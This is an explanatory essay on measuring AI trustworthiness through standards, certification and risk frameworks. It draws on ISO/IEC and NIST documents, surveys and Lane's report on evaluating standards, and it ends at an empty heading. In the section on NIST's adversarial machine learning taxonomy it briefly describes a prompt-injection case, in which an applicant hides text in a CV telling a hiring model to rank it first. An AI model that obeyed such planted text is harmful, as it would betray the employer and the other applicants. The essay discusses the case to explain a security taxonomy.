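# Whether the trustworthiness of AI systems can be measured through standards and assurance tools

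## What trust, trustworthiness and conformity assessment mean

Conformity assessment means showing that a product, organisation or person meets written requirements. It has long been required for electrical appliances and children's products, and governments and standards bodies now want to extend it to artificial intelligence. They argue that people must be able to trust AI systems before using them widely, and that standards, tests and certificates can show which systems deserve that trust.

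A hospital that wants software to read brain scans and alert a specialist to signs of a stroke might have to choose between two products at about the same price. One supplier is certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, and the other is not. Real hospitals face similar choices. Viz.ai, an American company that sells disease-detection software, announced in *Viz.ai Achieves ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026) that it had passed an audit by an independent body. The ICE Community, a trade outlet, relayed the company's statement that hospital systems "gain confidence in the safety and reliability" of its platform as a result.

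The hospital presumably cares about how many strokes the software misses on patients like its own, how often it raises a false alarm, and whether patients recover better because of it. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) sorted the published evidence on 173 radiology products certified for the European market into levels of this kind. Technical and diagnostic accuracy are the lowest levels, followed by effects on clinical decisions and patients, and then social and economic impact. The CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the EU, does not guarantee published evidence at any level. In an earlier review with the same main title, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) found no peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy for 64 of 100 CE-marked products on the market in 2020, though a maker may hold good trial data that it never published.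 The hospital can learn something different again from the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and explaining the difference requires some vocabulary.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's or organisation's willingness to rely on a system. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the system, and of the people who run it, that make reliance warranted. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) compares the two in a grid. It uses "overtrust" for when users have confidence in a system that does not warrant it, and "undertrust" for when they reject a system that is safe and reliable. The aim is calibrated trust, meaning confidence that matches what the system can and cannot do. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) points out that opacity alone can cause undertrust, because people may reject a sound system whose behaviour they cannot follow.

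In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill gives examples of trust placed well, withheld well, placed badly and withheld badly. Someone who counts on the newsagent to have the morning paper, and finds it there, has placed trust well. Savers withhold trust well when they keep their money away from a bank that makes too many mistakes and cannot answer sensible questions. Investors, many of them professionals, placed trust badly when they gave billions to Bernard Madoff, who stole the money. Some parents in Germany and the UK withheld trust badly when they refused the MMR vaccine for their children because they mistakenly believed it was riskier than measles.

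Polls can easily measure how much people trust a group. In a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll that O'Neill cites, 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said so of journalists. These figures are not evidence of how truthful doctors or journalists are. O'Neill likewise rejects the argument that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong. Trustworthiness is much harder to establish because the untrustworthy have to hide their dishonesty, since a false promise that anyone could see through would fail. On this view, an audit is worth having only if it shows whether its subject is trustworthy, and an audit that merely raises trust may do harm.

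Some philosophers doubt that the word "trust" applies to machines. Karen Jones argued in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, natural or artificial, because trusting involves expecting good will. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses her argument to distinguish trust from mere reliance. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) reports a reply by Simion and Kelp, who define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. They argue that an artefact has something like obligations in the norms that come with its function, whether that function was designed or acquired through the artefact's history. A stroke detector that misses strokes fails at its function, whether or not it can betray anyone. Standards work mostly needs only this thinner notion of trustworthiness, which also fits what people seem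 to want from machines. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) cites findings by Malle and Ullman that people chiefly ask whether a machine is reliable and capable, and keep questions of sincerity and ethics mainly for other humans.

### The international definition

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) together run the main system for worldwide standards. Their short vocabulary *Trustworthiness* (2022), numbered TS 5723, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". It covers all of information technology. According to its notes, the characteristics that matter vary with the context, product and technology. The notes list fifteen examples, from accountability and accuracy to transparency and usability. Fairness is not listed, but the wording does not exclude it. The notes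 also apply trustworthiness to organisations as well as products, services and data, and include both measurement and demonstration through objective evidence in verifiability.

This definition is sensible, but whoever applies it must still settle hard questions, including whose expectations count. Practitioners in the interview study *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) largely agreed that trustworthy software behaves robustly and repeatably, but each added something. A retail banker wanted processes that an auditor can trace. An interviewee in insurance put preventing data leaks first, and one in educational technology wanted human oversight. Another, who modernises company software, did not trust AI at all and thought trustworthiness came from the human checks and quality gates around the model. A policyholder whose claim the software rejected might expect an explanation and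 an appeal, and the definition gives no way to rank that expectation against the insurer's.

It also makes trustworthiness depend on how much people expect. On a literal reading, a mediocre system could qualify because its users expect little, while a better one fails because its users expect too much.

The ISO/IEC wording also leaves the method of verification open. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI, and Multimodal Systems* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) starts from that wording and arrives at eight dimensions: capability, robustness, safety, fairness, transparency, governance, oversight and efficiency. It prescribes no default weights for combining them, because the right weights depend on the use, and it does not offer its framework as a substitute for legal conformity assessment. Another team could start from the same wording and build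 quite a different instrument. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* goes further and rejects rating two systems on a single scale of trustworthiness, because the same drone may be trustworthy on one mission and not on another.

### Measuring one and reporting the other

Researchers who try to measure trustworthiness often measure trust instead. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed the proceedings from 2018 onwards of two AI ethics conferences, AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society) and FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). They found 241 articles by searching for the word "trustworthiness" and kept the 43 that did more than call for trustworthiness or mention it in passing.

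Some of the 43 studies asked participants to rate the system in a questionnaire. Others counted how often a participant's answer agreed with the AI's, or reported technical scores such as precision, the share of the system's positive predictions that are correct. Questionnaires and agreement counts describe the users rather than the system. An agreement count gives the same score to a participant who accepts every wrong answer and one who accepts every right answer. Mehrotra and colleagues call mixing these measures a "problematic conflation" of a psychological state with the properties of a system, and they find little theory connecting the two.

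They also found that 34 of the 43 papers gave no explicit verification or validation, meaning no check, in the laboratory or in real use, that the qualities were present. Five of the other nine relied on surveys, and so again on users' opinions. Without such checks, a reader cannot judge a measure's validity, the degree to which evidence supports the interpretation put on it. The sample is skewed, because a keyword search misses engineers who test for robustness or bias without calling it trustworthiness. The finding therefore applies to research labelled as trustworthiness at two venues, and probably less to AI testing in general.

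The review also points out that users who trust a product too much need to hear about its weaknesses, but the seller loses money by advertising them. This is the usual argument for having someone other than the seller check the product.

### Standards, certificates and a coffee pot

The basic terms are older than AI. In *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Carnahan and Phelps (2018) use the usual international definition of a standard: a document, agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that sets rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. A performance standard for coffee pots might limit how hot the handle may get, while a design standard would prescribe the handle's material. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance standards because a design standard would exclude a maker who had found a better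 material. They also warn that a standard covering a pot's cord but not its heating element can't show a buyer that the pot is electrically safe, however strictly a laboratory applies it.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled" and classifies the people who carry it out by their interest in the result.

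| Type of assessment | Who does it for the coffee pot | Name for the resulting statement |
|---|---|---|
| First-party | The manufacturer, or a consultant under its control | Declaration |
| Second-party | A hotel chain that is thinking of buying the pots | No agreed term |
| Third-party | A body independent of the manufacturer, with no interest as a user | Certification |

An outside consultant whom a manufacturer hires to audit its own factory counts as a first-party assessor. According to Carnahan and Phelps, a supplier's declaration generally suits cases where a faulty product would do little damage, or where penalties and recalls work well. Certification can give more confidence, because the certifier must be impartial. Many schemes add surveillance, in which the certifier takes products from shops and tests them again.

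Accreditation is formal recognition that a laboratory or certifier is competent to do its work. This chain of checks ends with the accreditation bodies, which declare their own conformity with a standard for such bodies and may also be assessed by staff of similar bodies. All of this falls under assurance, the broad term for gathering and presenting evidence to give other people justified confidence in a claim.

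ISO/IEC describes a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated". TS 5723 defines trustworthiness in terms of stakeholders' expectations, but does not require that they be stated. An assessor can check only written requirements, so a system may meet all of them and still fail to meet expectations that nobody wrote down. A certificate's assurance is also not in itself a legal guarantee.

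### Standards for products, tests and organisations

Standards can cover products, test methods or management systems. A product standard for the coffee pot sets limits that the pot must meet. A test-method standard specifies how to measure the heat of the handle, so that two laboratories get comparable figures, but it need not set a limit. A management-system standard covers how the company sets objectives, assigns responsibility, keeps records and corrects mistakes. One example is ISO 9001, on quality management, and a factory can be certified to it whatever it makes.

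AI standards include more than one of these kinds. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* lists ISO/IEC 4213, on performance metrics for tasks such as classification, and the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard.

The certificate shows the hospital that an independent auditor found defined responsibilities, risk management and impact assessments in the supplier's AI work. Such a company is perhaps more likely to notice when its software starts to fail, so the certificate is of some use. But it does not include a rate of missed strokes, and the supplier without one may have the more accurate product. Viz.ai's statement about confidence in the "safety and reliability" of its platform goes beyond what a certificate of this type can support. To compare the two products, the hospital would need test results for both, ideally on its own patients.

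### The bodies involved

NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, does research on measurement and publishes voluntary guidelines, which are not standards in ISO's sense. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates American and foreign AI systems and makes voluntary agreements with leading developers to test models for national-security risks before release. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC, writes most of the general international standards for AI. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the joint AI committee of two European standards organisations, drafts the standards meant to support the EU AI Act. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, publishes its own standards, including some on ethics in system design.

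NIST has ranked AI topics by how ready they are for standards. It lists terminology, testing methods and testing metrics among the topics that are urgent and ready. It says conformity assessment and testing datasets are also needed but require more scientific work first, and that explainability needs "significant foundational work".

### From a goal to a certificate

For the stroke software, getting from a public goal to a certificate that a hospital could use would take six steps. Anything left out at one step is also missing from the later steps, and the buyer usually sees only the last one.

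1. A legislature or standards body settles on a goal, such as getting hospitals to adopt diagnostic software that doctors and patients can trust.
2. Experts list what could go wrong: missed strokes, worse results for some groups of patients, leaked scans, doctors who stop looking for themselves.
3. They turn the risks into qualities to assess, such as accuracy, fairness, privacy and human oversight.
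4. Evaluators choose the data and procedures that will produce a number or a finding for each quality.
5. Someone decides how many missed strokes are too many, and whether high accuracy can make up for weak privacy.
6. An assessor compares the evidence with the requirements and issues a statement, and the hospital decides how far to rely on it.

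## Why standards bodies treat trust as a condition for deploying AI

Governments and standards bodies mostly want trust in AI for the sake of wider use. Their argument has three premises:

1. People and organisations use only the AI systems that they trust.
2. They trust a system once someone has shown it to be trustworthy.
3. Standards and measurement can show this.

If all three hold, better standards should speed up the adoption of AI, and its economic and social benefits should arrive sooner.

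### The argument in American and European policy

In February 2019 an executive order directed NIST to plan the federal government's role in AI standards. In the plan it published that August, *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), NIST called greater trust in AI technologies "a key element in accelerating their adoption", said that the ability to measure trustworthiness was limited, and proposed standards and related tools as a remedy.

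Elsewhere in the plan, NIST warned that standards written too early may not reflect the technology, and that companies may not adopt standards written too late because they have already built around something else. It said both mistakes hinder innovation. It also questioned whether there was yet enough science to support standards on ethical and social issues.

In 2023 Elham Tabassi, the head of NIST's trustworthy-AI programme, told two House subcommittees that standards and measurements were "critical to advancing trust in digital products and services" (*Balancing Knowledge and Governance*). Tabassi added that nobody can decide whether to deploy a system from its accuracy figures alone, because people can tolerate fewer errors as the possible harm grows.

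American leadership was already the theme of the 2019 plan. In its March 2026 slides, NIST says its Information Technology Laboratory aims to strengthen trust in AI, accelerate adoption and expand "U.S. AI dominance". A new accelerator programme is to produce "gold standards" so that American developers and users will "trust and adopt AI". Such goals can affect which risks an agency lists. They also seem to be based on the assumption that tests will show AI systems to be trustworthy. But an accurate test sometimes shows that a system is unsafe, and a hospital that reads the result should delay buying it. Standards speed up adoption only where people now distrust systems that deserve more trust, or where developers improve their systems in order to pass.

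The European Union reasons similarly. In a 2020 white paper, the European Commission named lack of trust as a main obstacle to wider use of AI. Article 1 of the EU AI Act lists promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among the Act's purposes, along with protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. That protection would still be a reason for the Act even if people were willing to use AI they don't trust, so the European case depends less on the link between trust and adoption than the one in the American slides.

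### NIST's formula for user trust

NIST once tried to model how a system's qualities lead users to trust it. *Trust and Artificial Intelligence* (Stanton and Jensen, 2021), a draft report numbered NISTIR 8332, takes an example from earlier research on automation, in which some people used automated banking machines and others did not. The machines were the same, so the difference had to lie in the people. A system can therefore meet every technical requirement and still go unused, which is a problem for the idea that people trust any system shown to be trustworthy.

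For a user $u$, a system $s$ and a context $a$, the draft gives trust as

$$T(u,s,a) = UTP(u) \times PST(u,s,a)$$

$UTP$, or user trust potential, is the user's general readiness to trust AI, which may depend on personality, culture, age, gender, technical competence and experience. $PST$, or perceived system trustworthiness, is a user experience score (mainly how easy and pleasant the system is to use) multiplied by $PTT$, the user's judgement of nine technical characteristics: accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy.

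$$PTT = \sum_{c=1}^{9} p_c \, s_c \qquad p_c = \frac{q_c}{\sum_i q_i} \qquad s_c = \frac{m_c}{r_a}$$

The user rates how much each of nine characteristics matters, from 1 to 10. A characteristic's pertinence, $p_c$, is its rating, $q_c$, divided by the total of all nine ratings. Its sufficiency, $s_c$, is the system's measured value on that characteristic, $m_c$, divided by the risk of the situation, $r_a$, which also runs from 1 to 10. Stanton and Jensen worked through two imaginary cases, a doctor using a diagnostic system in critical care and a student using a music recommender. The calculations for accuracy are as follows.

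| | Doctor | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of accuracy, out of all ratings | 9 of 65 | 9 of 44 |
| Pertinence | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Measured accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Risk | 10 | 2 |
| Sufficiency | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Contribution to perceived technical trustworthiness | 0.012 | 0.092 |

(The draft misprints the doctor's pertinence as 0.12.)

Adding up all nine characteristics from the draft's figures gives about 0.07 for the diagnostic system and 0.29 for the music recommender. Yet the diagnostic system equals or beats the recommender on every measured characteristic, with 85% against 5% for safety, for example. The result makes sense as a model of trust, because the doctor has far more to lose, but it would be useless as a measure of trustworthiness. Even a diagnostic system with 100% on every characteristic could not score above 0.10 at the highest level of risk, and a better interface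 could double the user's trust without preventing any wrong diagnoses.

The draft takes the measured values as given. Stanton and Jensen expected other groups at NIST to develop the standards for measuring them, and did not say what it would mean for a system to be 75% explainable. They presented the multiplication as an illustration and listed seven open research questions, including how to rate risk. In the agency's news release (NIST, 2021), Stanton described trust as "how the user thinks and feels about the system". According to *Understanding "Trustworthy" AI*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, Stanton also asked other scientists what work could validate the model experimentally. NIST withdrew the draft in January 2023, and its withdrawal notice gives no reason.

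### Use without trust

More than a billion people now use AI, and many of them say they don't trust it. Few AI systems carry any certificate of trustworthiness. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), partly funded by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. It found that 66% used AI regularly and 54% were wary of trusting it. IT-Online reports that people in 17 countries had become less trusting since they were last surveyed, before the release of ChatGPT in 2022. AI use grew very quickly over the same period.

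Newer American surveys also find that many people use AI while doubting it. In *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), 65% of US adults surveyed in May 2026 said they had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Half were not confident that most people would use AI appropriately and effectively. AP-NORC (2026) asked about daily rather than weekly use, and found that daily use of chatbots rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026 while scepticism about AI continued. The gap between use and trust was widest in a Census Bureau survey of June 2025. According to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026), 35% of respondents said someone in their household had used AI to find information, and 14% of people trusted that information. The first figure is for households and the second for individuals, so the true gap may be smaller.

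People use AI without trusting it, at least in the sense that surveys measure, but use may still increase with trust. In the emerging economies that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed, 80% of people use AI regularly and 57% trust it, compared with 58% and 39% in advanced economies. Trust may encourage use, but using AI may also lead people to trust it, or a third factor such as age or training may affect both. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations.

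In the psychological model by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman that Stanton and Jensen drew on, people take a risk on someone when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive. Very little trust is therefore enough for a wary person to let a chatbot fix a spreadsheet. This explains the person's behavior better than treating use as proof of trust. The person does trust the chatbot for that task, in the sense of being willing to rely on it, but if use always proves trust, the premise that people must trust AI to use it is true by definition and no longer predicts that anyone will hold back. Gillespie and colleagues also found that people have more faith in AI's technical ability than in its safety, security or effects on society, which helps explain why they use it for its benefits despite their worries.

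Some of these users probably rely on AI too much. In the same survey, two in three employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said AI had led them to make mistakes at work. Better evidence about the systems might lead them to use AI less, or at least to check its output more, so measurement could succeed without increasing adoption.

### Hospitals, courts and public agencies

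None of this shows what institutions will do. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe lives with the result of a bad answer and can stop using it at any time. A hospital chooses software on behalf of patients who have no say, may have to defend the choice in court, and can't easily switch once the software is tied into its records. The same goes for a court that uses software to help decide on bail. If trust affects adoption at all, it should do so in institutions like these.

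Some evidence suggests that deploying AI depends on trust. NIST's *A Report to Congress* (March 2022) describes a questionnaire on AI standards needs in which several federal agencies asked for work on conformity assessment and risk management, and for common contract language setting out what AI vendors must provide. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) quotes research by Zytek and colleagues on experts who have to use machine-learning predictions in high-stakes decisions, often with no training in the technology. Some did not trust the model, or had no way to resolve cases where its prediction conflicted with their own judgement.

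Consumer and institutional uses of AI overlap, though. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reports polls showing that people increasingly consult chatbots, even about their own health. The stakes can be as high as in a clinic, but nobody has to approve the purchase.

It is also unclear whether institutions are asking for trust. Stanton and Jensen cite the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who described contracts and rules as "economizing on trust", meaning that they reduce how much people have to worry about trust without replacing it. An agency that asks for standard contract language may want terms it can enforce, or a document to point to if the purchase goes wrong. A European hospital buys diagnostic software with a CE mark because the law requires the mark, whatever its doctors think of the product. In cases like these, standards could speed up adoption without changing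 trust much. Stanton and Jensen also cite Hill and O'Hara's legal argument that regulation can increase distrust, since people may infer that the other party would behave badly without it.

Standards are therefore more likely to help adoption among institutions than among consumers, but trust may not be the reason. Institutional buyers may not learn much about a system from its certificate.

### No shared way to measure the effect of standards

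In a January 2026 report for NIST (NIST GCR 26-069), Lane, an emerita professor at New York University, examined how to find out whether AI standards achieve their goals. The report does not necessarily represent NIST's views. Lane found no "formal or shared method" for measuring how standards development affects innovation and trust. There is little research on whether standards of any kind achieve their goals, and most of it is descriptive. For emerging technologies such as AI, such research is "even more scarce or nonexistent". One reason, Lane suggests, is that people often treat a published standard as an end in itself.

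This is a striking gap, given that NIST had been making the argument since 2019. Lane also writes later in the report that consensus standards developed with the people who will use them "inevitably" increase innovation and trust. Nothing in the report establishes this claim, which is what the proposed evaluations would test.

NIST has one estimate of the kind Lane wants, for its tests of search technology. Tabassi's testimony cites a 2010 NIST study which found that without these tests Americans would have spent 3.5 billion more hours using search engines between 1999 and 2009. But the tests were shared test collections, not written standards, and the estimated benefit came from better search engines. It did not depend on users knowing about the tests or trusting search engines more because of them.

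Lane proposes starting with a theory of change, which is a written account of how an intervention should lead to its goal. For a standard, the inputs include experts' time and existing research, the activities are drafting and reaching consensus, and the output is the published document. The outcomes, chiefly adoption of the standard, should then lead to goals such as faster innovation and trustworthy systems. A standards body controls only the steps up to publication, so counting meetings and documents can't show whether a standard had any effect. Even adoption is hard to observe, so Lane suggests looking at purchases, downloads, citations and surveys of possible users.

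The evaluator then has to estimate the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the standard. Suppose government agencies adopt a standard for handling records, and over the next year their rate of wrongly matched records falls from 5% to 2%. If agencies without the standard went from 5% to 3% in the same year because everyone's software improved, the standard accounts for only one of the three percentage points. The comparison group might also use a different standard, since the practical choice is often between two standards.

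Organisations that adopt an AI standard are hard to compare with those that don't, because adoption is mostly voluntary and careful organisations may be both more likely to adopt a standard and less likely to make errors anyway. Lane recommends comparing changes over time in the two groups (difference in differences), which removes any fixed gap between them but still gives the wrong result if the careful organisations were also improving faster. One product may also follow several standards at once, and a result from one industry may not apply to another. The effects of a standard may also take years to appear. Investments in agricultural research most commonly took 11 to 20 years to pay off, and although Lane thinks AI's pace may bring results sooner, the systems that a standard was written for may no longer be in use by then.

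Nobody has yet applied this approach to AI standards or, Lane says, to standards more generally. Economists have used it widely, notably to evaluate development programmes. Lane acknowledges that some standards may have too few cases, or too many other influences, for a full evaluation.

### Lane's example: matching records

Lane illustrates the approach with data integration, which combines records from different sources. Its central task is entity resolution, or deciding whether two records refer to the same person or thing. Matching two files of 25 rows each takes 625 comparisons, and matching two files of a million rows each takes a trillion. Nobody can do that by hand, so organisations increasingly use AI.

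One possible standard would define common terms for types of AI and types of task. This would help agencies that want to combine education and employment records tell each other how they had matched a dataset and how well the method worked. An evaluator could then compare how quickly agencies deploy their matching tools, and how often the tools fail, before and after the standard or between sectors with and without one.

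Another would cover testing methods for health records. A single medical examination can leave records with the practice, a laboratory and one or more insurers, each identifying the patient differently. Lane points out that many people who combine such records lack training in choosing between accuracy, precision and recall (the share of true matches that the system finds). If two files each list the same million patients once, only a million of the trillion possible pairs are true matches, and with less overlap there are fewer. A program that labelled every pair "no match" would therefore be at least 99.9999% accurate but would find none of the true matches. A standard could require whoever reports a figure to explain why that measure suits the purpose. Lane hopes this would eventually reduce misleading or harmful information in patients' records.

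The remaining case is training data for social services. Records of benefits and earnings contain typing errors and gaps, which may be more common for some groups, and a model trained on these records can repeat the errors. Programme staff usually have no benchmark for checking the records. With a standard for data quality, an evaluator could measure errors overall and for each community, and later count how many people an agency wrongly refused or overpaid.

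Lane traces the education case through to its goal. A data-security standard reassures more states that they can safely link school records with earnings. The linked records give better information about what people earn after different courses, students and parents use it to choose courses, and the workforce gains more of the skills that employers need, or higher wages. Someone could count something at each stage, but wages depend on so much else that the effect of one security standard would probably be impossible to detect at the last stage.

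The accuracy of record matching is easier to measure than trust, because two records either belong to the same person or do not, and an evaluator with good reference data can count the mistakes. Lane lists "greater trust in those systems" among the possible outcomes of the terminology standard without saying how to measure it, although the aim given elsewhere in the report is "justified trust". To test whether trust is justified, an evaluator would need to know how often caseworkers accept the system's matches and how often those matches are right. If a standard raised the acceptance rate but left accuracy unchanged, adoption would rise and more people could lose benefits because of someone else's records.

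## How economic and social goals shape lists of AI risks

Assessors mostly test a system for harms that somebody has already written down. A risk taxonomy is an ordered list of such harms or attacks. Whoever makes one has to decide what to protect, name what could damage it, group the harms and rank them. Each step requires a judgement about what matters.

A retailer that wants software to rank applications for warehouse jobs might set out to protect only itself. Its list of risks would then probably include lawsuits, bad publicity and new staff who soon leave. Companies do need lists like this. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces draft guidance that would help them describe technology risks "in financial, mission, and reputational terms", so that executives can compare these with other business risks. On such a list, wrongly rejecting a good applicant matters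 only if it harms the company. If the retailer also wants to protect applicants, the rejection is a harm even if nobody finds out.

Naming the harms depends on values as well as facts. Suppose the software marks down applicants who live more than an hour away, and these people do leave the job sooner on average. The retailer might call this good prediction, while an applicant who can't afford to live nearby might call it unfair, even if they agree on every fact about the software.

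The way a list groups AI risks affects what an assessor finds. Suppose software assesses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them disabled, and misjudges 40% of the disabled applicants and 5% of the others. An assessor who files all these errors under "accuracy" could report an overall error rate of about 7% and stop there. A separate heading for discrimination would give the assessor a reason to calculate the rate for each group, which would reveal the 40% error rate among disabled applicants.

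The last step is ranking. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a composite of how probable an event is and how bad its consequences would be. A simple way to combine them is to multiply. Suppose the retailer holds records on 10,000 applicants, with a 1% chance each year that all of them leak, and the software wrongly rejects 50 good applicants a year. Count a leaked record as one unit of harm and a wrongful rejection as $w$ units:

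$$\text{leak} = 0.01 \times 10{,}000 \times 1 = 100 \qquad \text{rejections} = 50 \times w$$

The rejections rank higher if $w$ is more than 2. Better data on leaks and rejections would improve the estimates of 1% and 50, but could not determine $w$.

NIST lets each organisation using its framework decide how much risk it is ready to bear (its risk tolerance) and which of its risks are highest. NIST also acknowledges that measurement can reveal a trade-off between two qualities, such as privacy and accuracy, without settling it. The right choice depends on "the values at play in the relevant context", and NIST asks organisations to justify their choice openly.

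### NIST's wording and what it proves

The goals behind a list of AI risks can change when the government changes. Comparing an agency's descriptions of its own work over time is one way to look for this. NIST's *AI Fact Sheet* (April 2024) describes the aim as cultivating trust in AI in ways that "enhance safety and security and improve quality of life". The corresponding words on a later NIST web page, *Artificial intelligence*, are "economic security, competitiveness, and quality of life".

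The later page uses NIST's standard language, so its economic wording does not show that NIST replaced safety with economics. The agency's general mission statement, which covers all its work, already lists innovation, industrial competitiveness, economic security and quality of life. The 2024 fact sheet has the more unusual wording, which probably came from an October 2023 executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI that the fact sheet mentions several times.

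Wording can also change without any change in substance. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", or "SI". Dickey writes in *AI by any other name?* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still write "AI". NIST now publishes drafts about "SI systems", but the retailer's software works the same way it did in August.

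NIST's measurement plans are better evidence. In the 2024 fact sheet, NIST said it had typically measured accuracy and robustness and was looking into safety, bias, interpretability and transparency. Its slides from March 2026 instead emphasise consistent measurement of "performance, reliability, and security" and don't mention bias. CAISI, its testing centre, coordinates tests for cyber, chemical and biological risks, and looks for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in AI from adversary countries.

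The content has shifted towards national security and trade. This doesn't show that NIST has given up on the other qualities, since the same slides present the AI Risk Management Framework, which covers fairness, as current guidance.

### People, organisations and ecosystems

Congress called for the *AI Risk Management Framework* in a 2020 law, and NIST published it in January 2023. More than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's page on the framework. The framework is voluntary and meant for any sector.

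The framework sorts possible harms by who or what suffers them:

- **People:** an individual may lose rights, safety or economic opportunity, a group may face discrimination, and a society may suffer damage to democratic participation or access to education.
- **Organisations:** a company may have its operations disrupted, lose money, suffer a security breach or lose its good name.
- **Ecosystems:** here NIST includes the global financial system and supply chains as well as the natural environment.

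The list is broad, and NIST doesn't rank its three groups, so the retailer could worry more about its reputation than about its applicants and still be using the framework. The one limit NIST sets is that where severe harm is already occurring, or a catastrophe is possible, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risk.

Users of the framework first map the risks of a particular system and then measure them. The measurement part covers validity and reliability, safety, security, transparency, explanations, privacy, fairness and environmental impact. Users are meant to start with the most significant risks and to document any that they will not or cannot measure. That documentation could be very useful to a buyer, who otherwise cannot tell a harm that the assessor ruled out from one that nobody checked.

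The people most exposed to a harm have a limited part in drawing up lists of AI risks. In an early concept paper for the framework, NIST described people who might experience "potential harm or inequities" as an audience and a "key motivating factor". The final version puts potentially affected people in a separate audience that "informs" the primary one, made up of those who design, develop, deploy, evaluate and use AI. NIST encourages the primary audience to consult widely, but the retailer and its supplier draw up the list for the hiring software, and applicants contribute only if the two companies ask them.

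### Twelve risks of generative AI

NIST calls an application of the framework to a particular setting or technology a profile. In July 2024 it published one for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content. NIST (2024) gave it the number AI 600-1. The twelve risks in *NIST AI 600-1* are:

1. help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
2. confabulation, or stating false things confidently
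3. dangerous, violent or hateful content
4. loss of data privacy
5. environmental impacts
6. harmful bias and homogenisation, where outputs become too alike
7. poor arrangements between people and AI, such as relying on it too much
8. damage to information integrity, which includes misinformation
9. weaker information security
10. infringement of intellectual property
11. obscene or abusive content
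12. faults inherited from other companies' models, data or components

NIST lists the risks alphabetically rather than by importance, so weapons come first because their heading begins with "CBRN". It chose risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, rather than the gravest risks. For example, *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024) explains that NIST accepts that much of the information about weapons is already public, but is concerned that language models could help people without scientific training to analyse it.

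The process behind the list also affected the advice. In the April 2024 draft, NIST credited a public working group with identifying the risks. In a passage of the final text reprinted in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*, NIST explains that the group concentrated on governance, the origin of content, testing before deployment, and disclosure of incidents. The profile's suggested actions mainly address those four subjects, so it can list a risk but offer little guidance on dealing with it.

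For the retailer, the profile adds harms that a general list could miss. A language model that summarises applications might invent a two-year gap in someone's employment. If many employers buy software built on the same model, they could all reject the same applicant for the same bad reason. That is much worse for the applicant than a mistake by a single employer, although each employer's error rate would look the same in both cases.

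### A list organised around attackers

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy AI 100-2, classifies deliberate attacks on AI systems partly by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Broadly, an attacker may want to stop a system from working, make it give wrong results, extract private information or put it to a forbidden use.

An applicant who hides text in a CV telling the model to rank it first is an attacker in this sense. If the software ranks older applicants lower because it learned from the retailer's past hiring, there is no attacker, so the problem falls outside the taxonomy. That scope is reasonable for a security guide, but the retailer would miss the problem if it assessed only security.

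Even this fairly technical list involves a choice about whom to protect. The taxonomy is based on the interests of those who want the system to work as designed, so a person who alters their photographs to defeat face recognition counts as an attacker, whatever one thinks of the people who run the system.

A new edition, SP 2400-102, is open for comment until 18 December 2026. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, and includes a new index of attacks on them. These changes have an obvious technical reason, since companies now use agents widely and agents can do things that chatbots can't. The draft also replaces the term "AI" with "SI", a change that has no obvious technical reason.

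### The order to revise the framework

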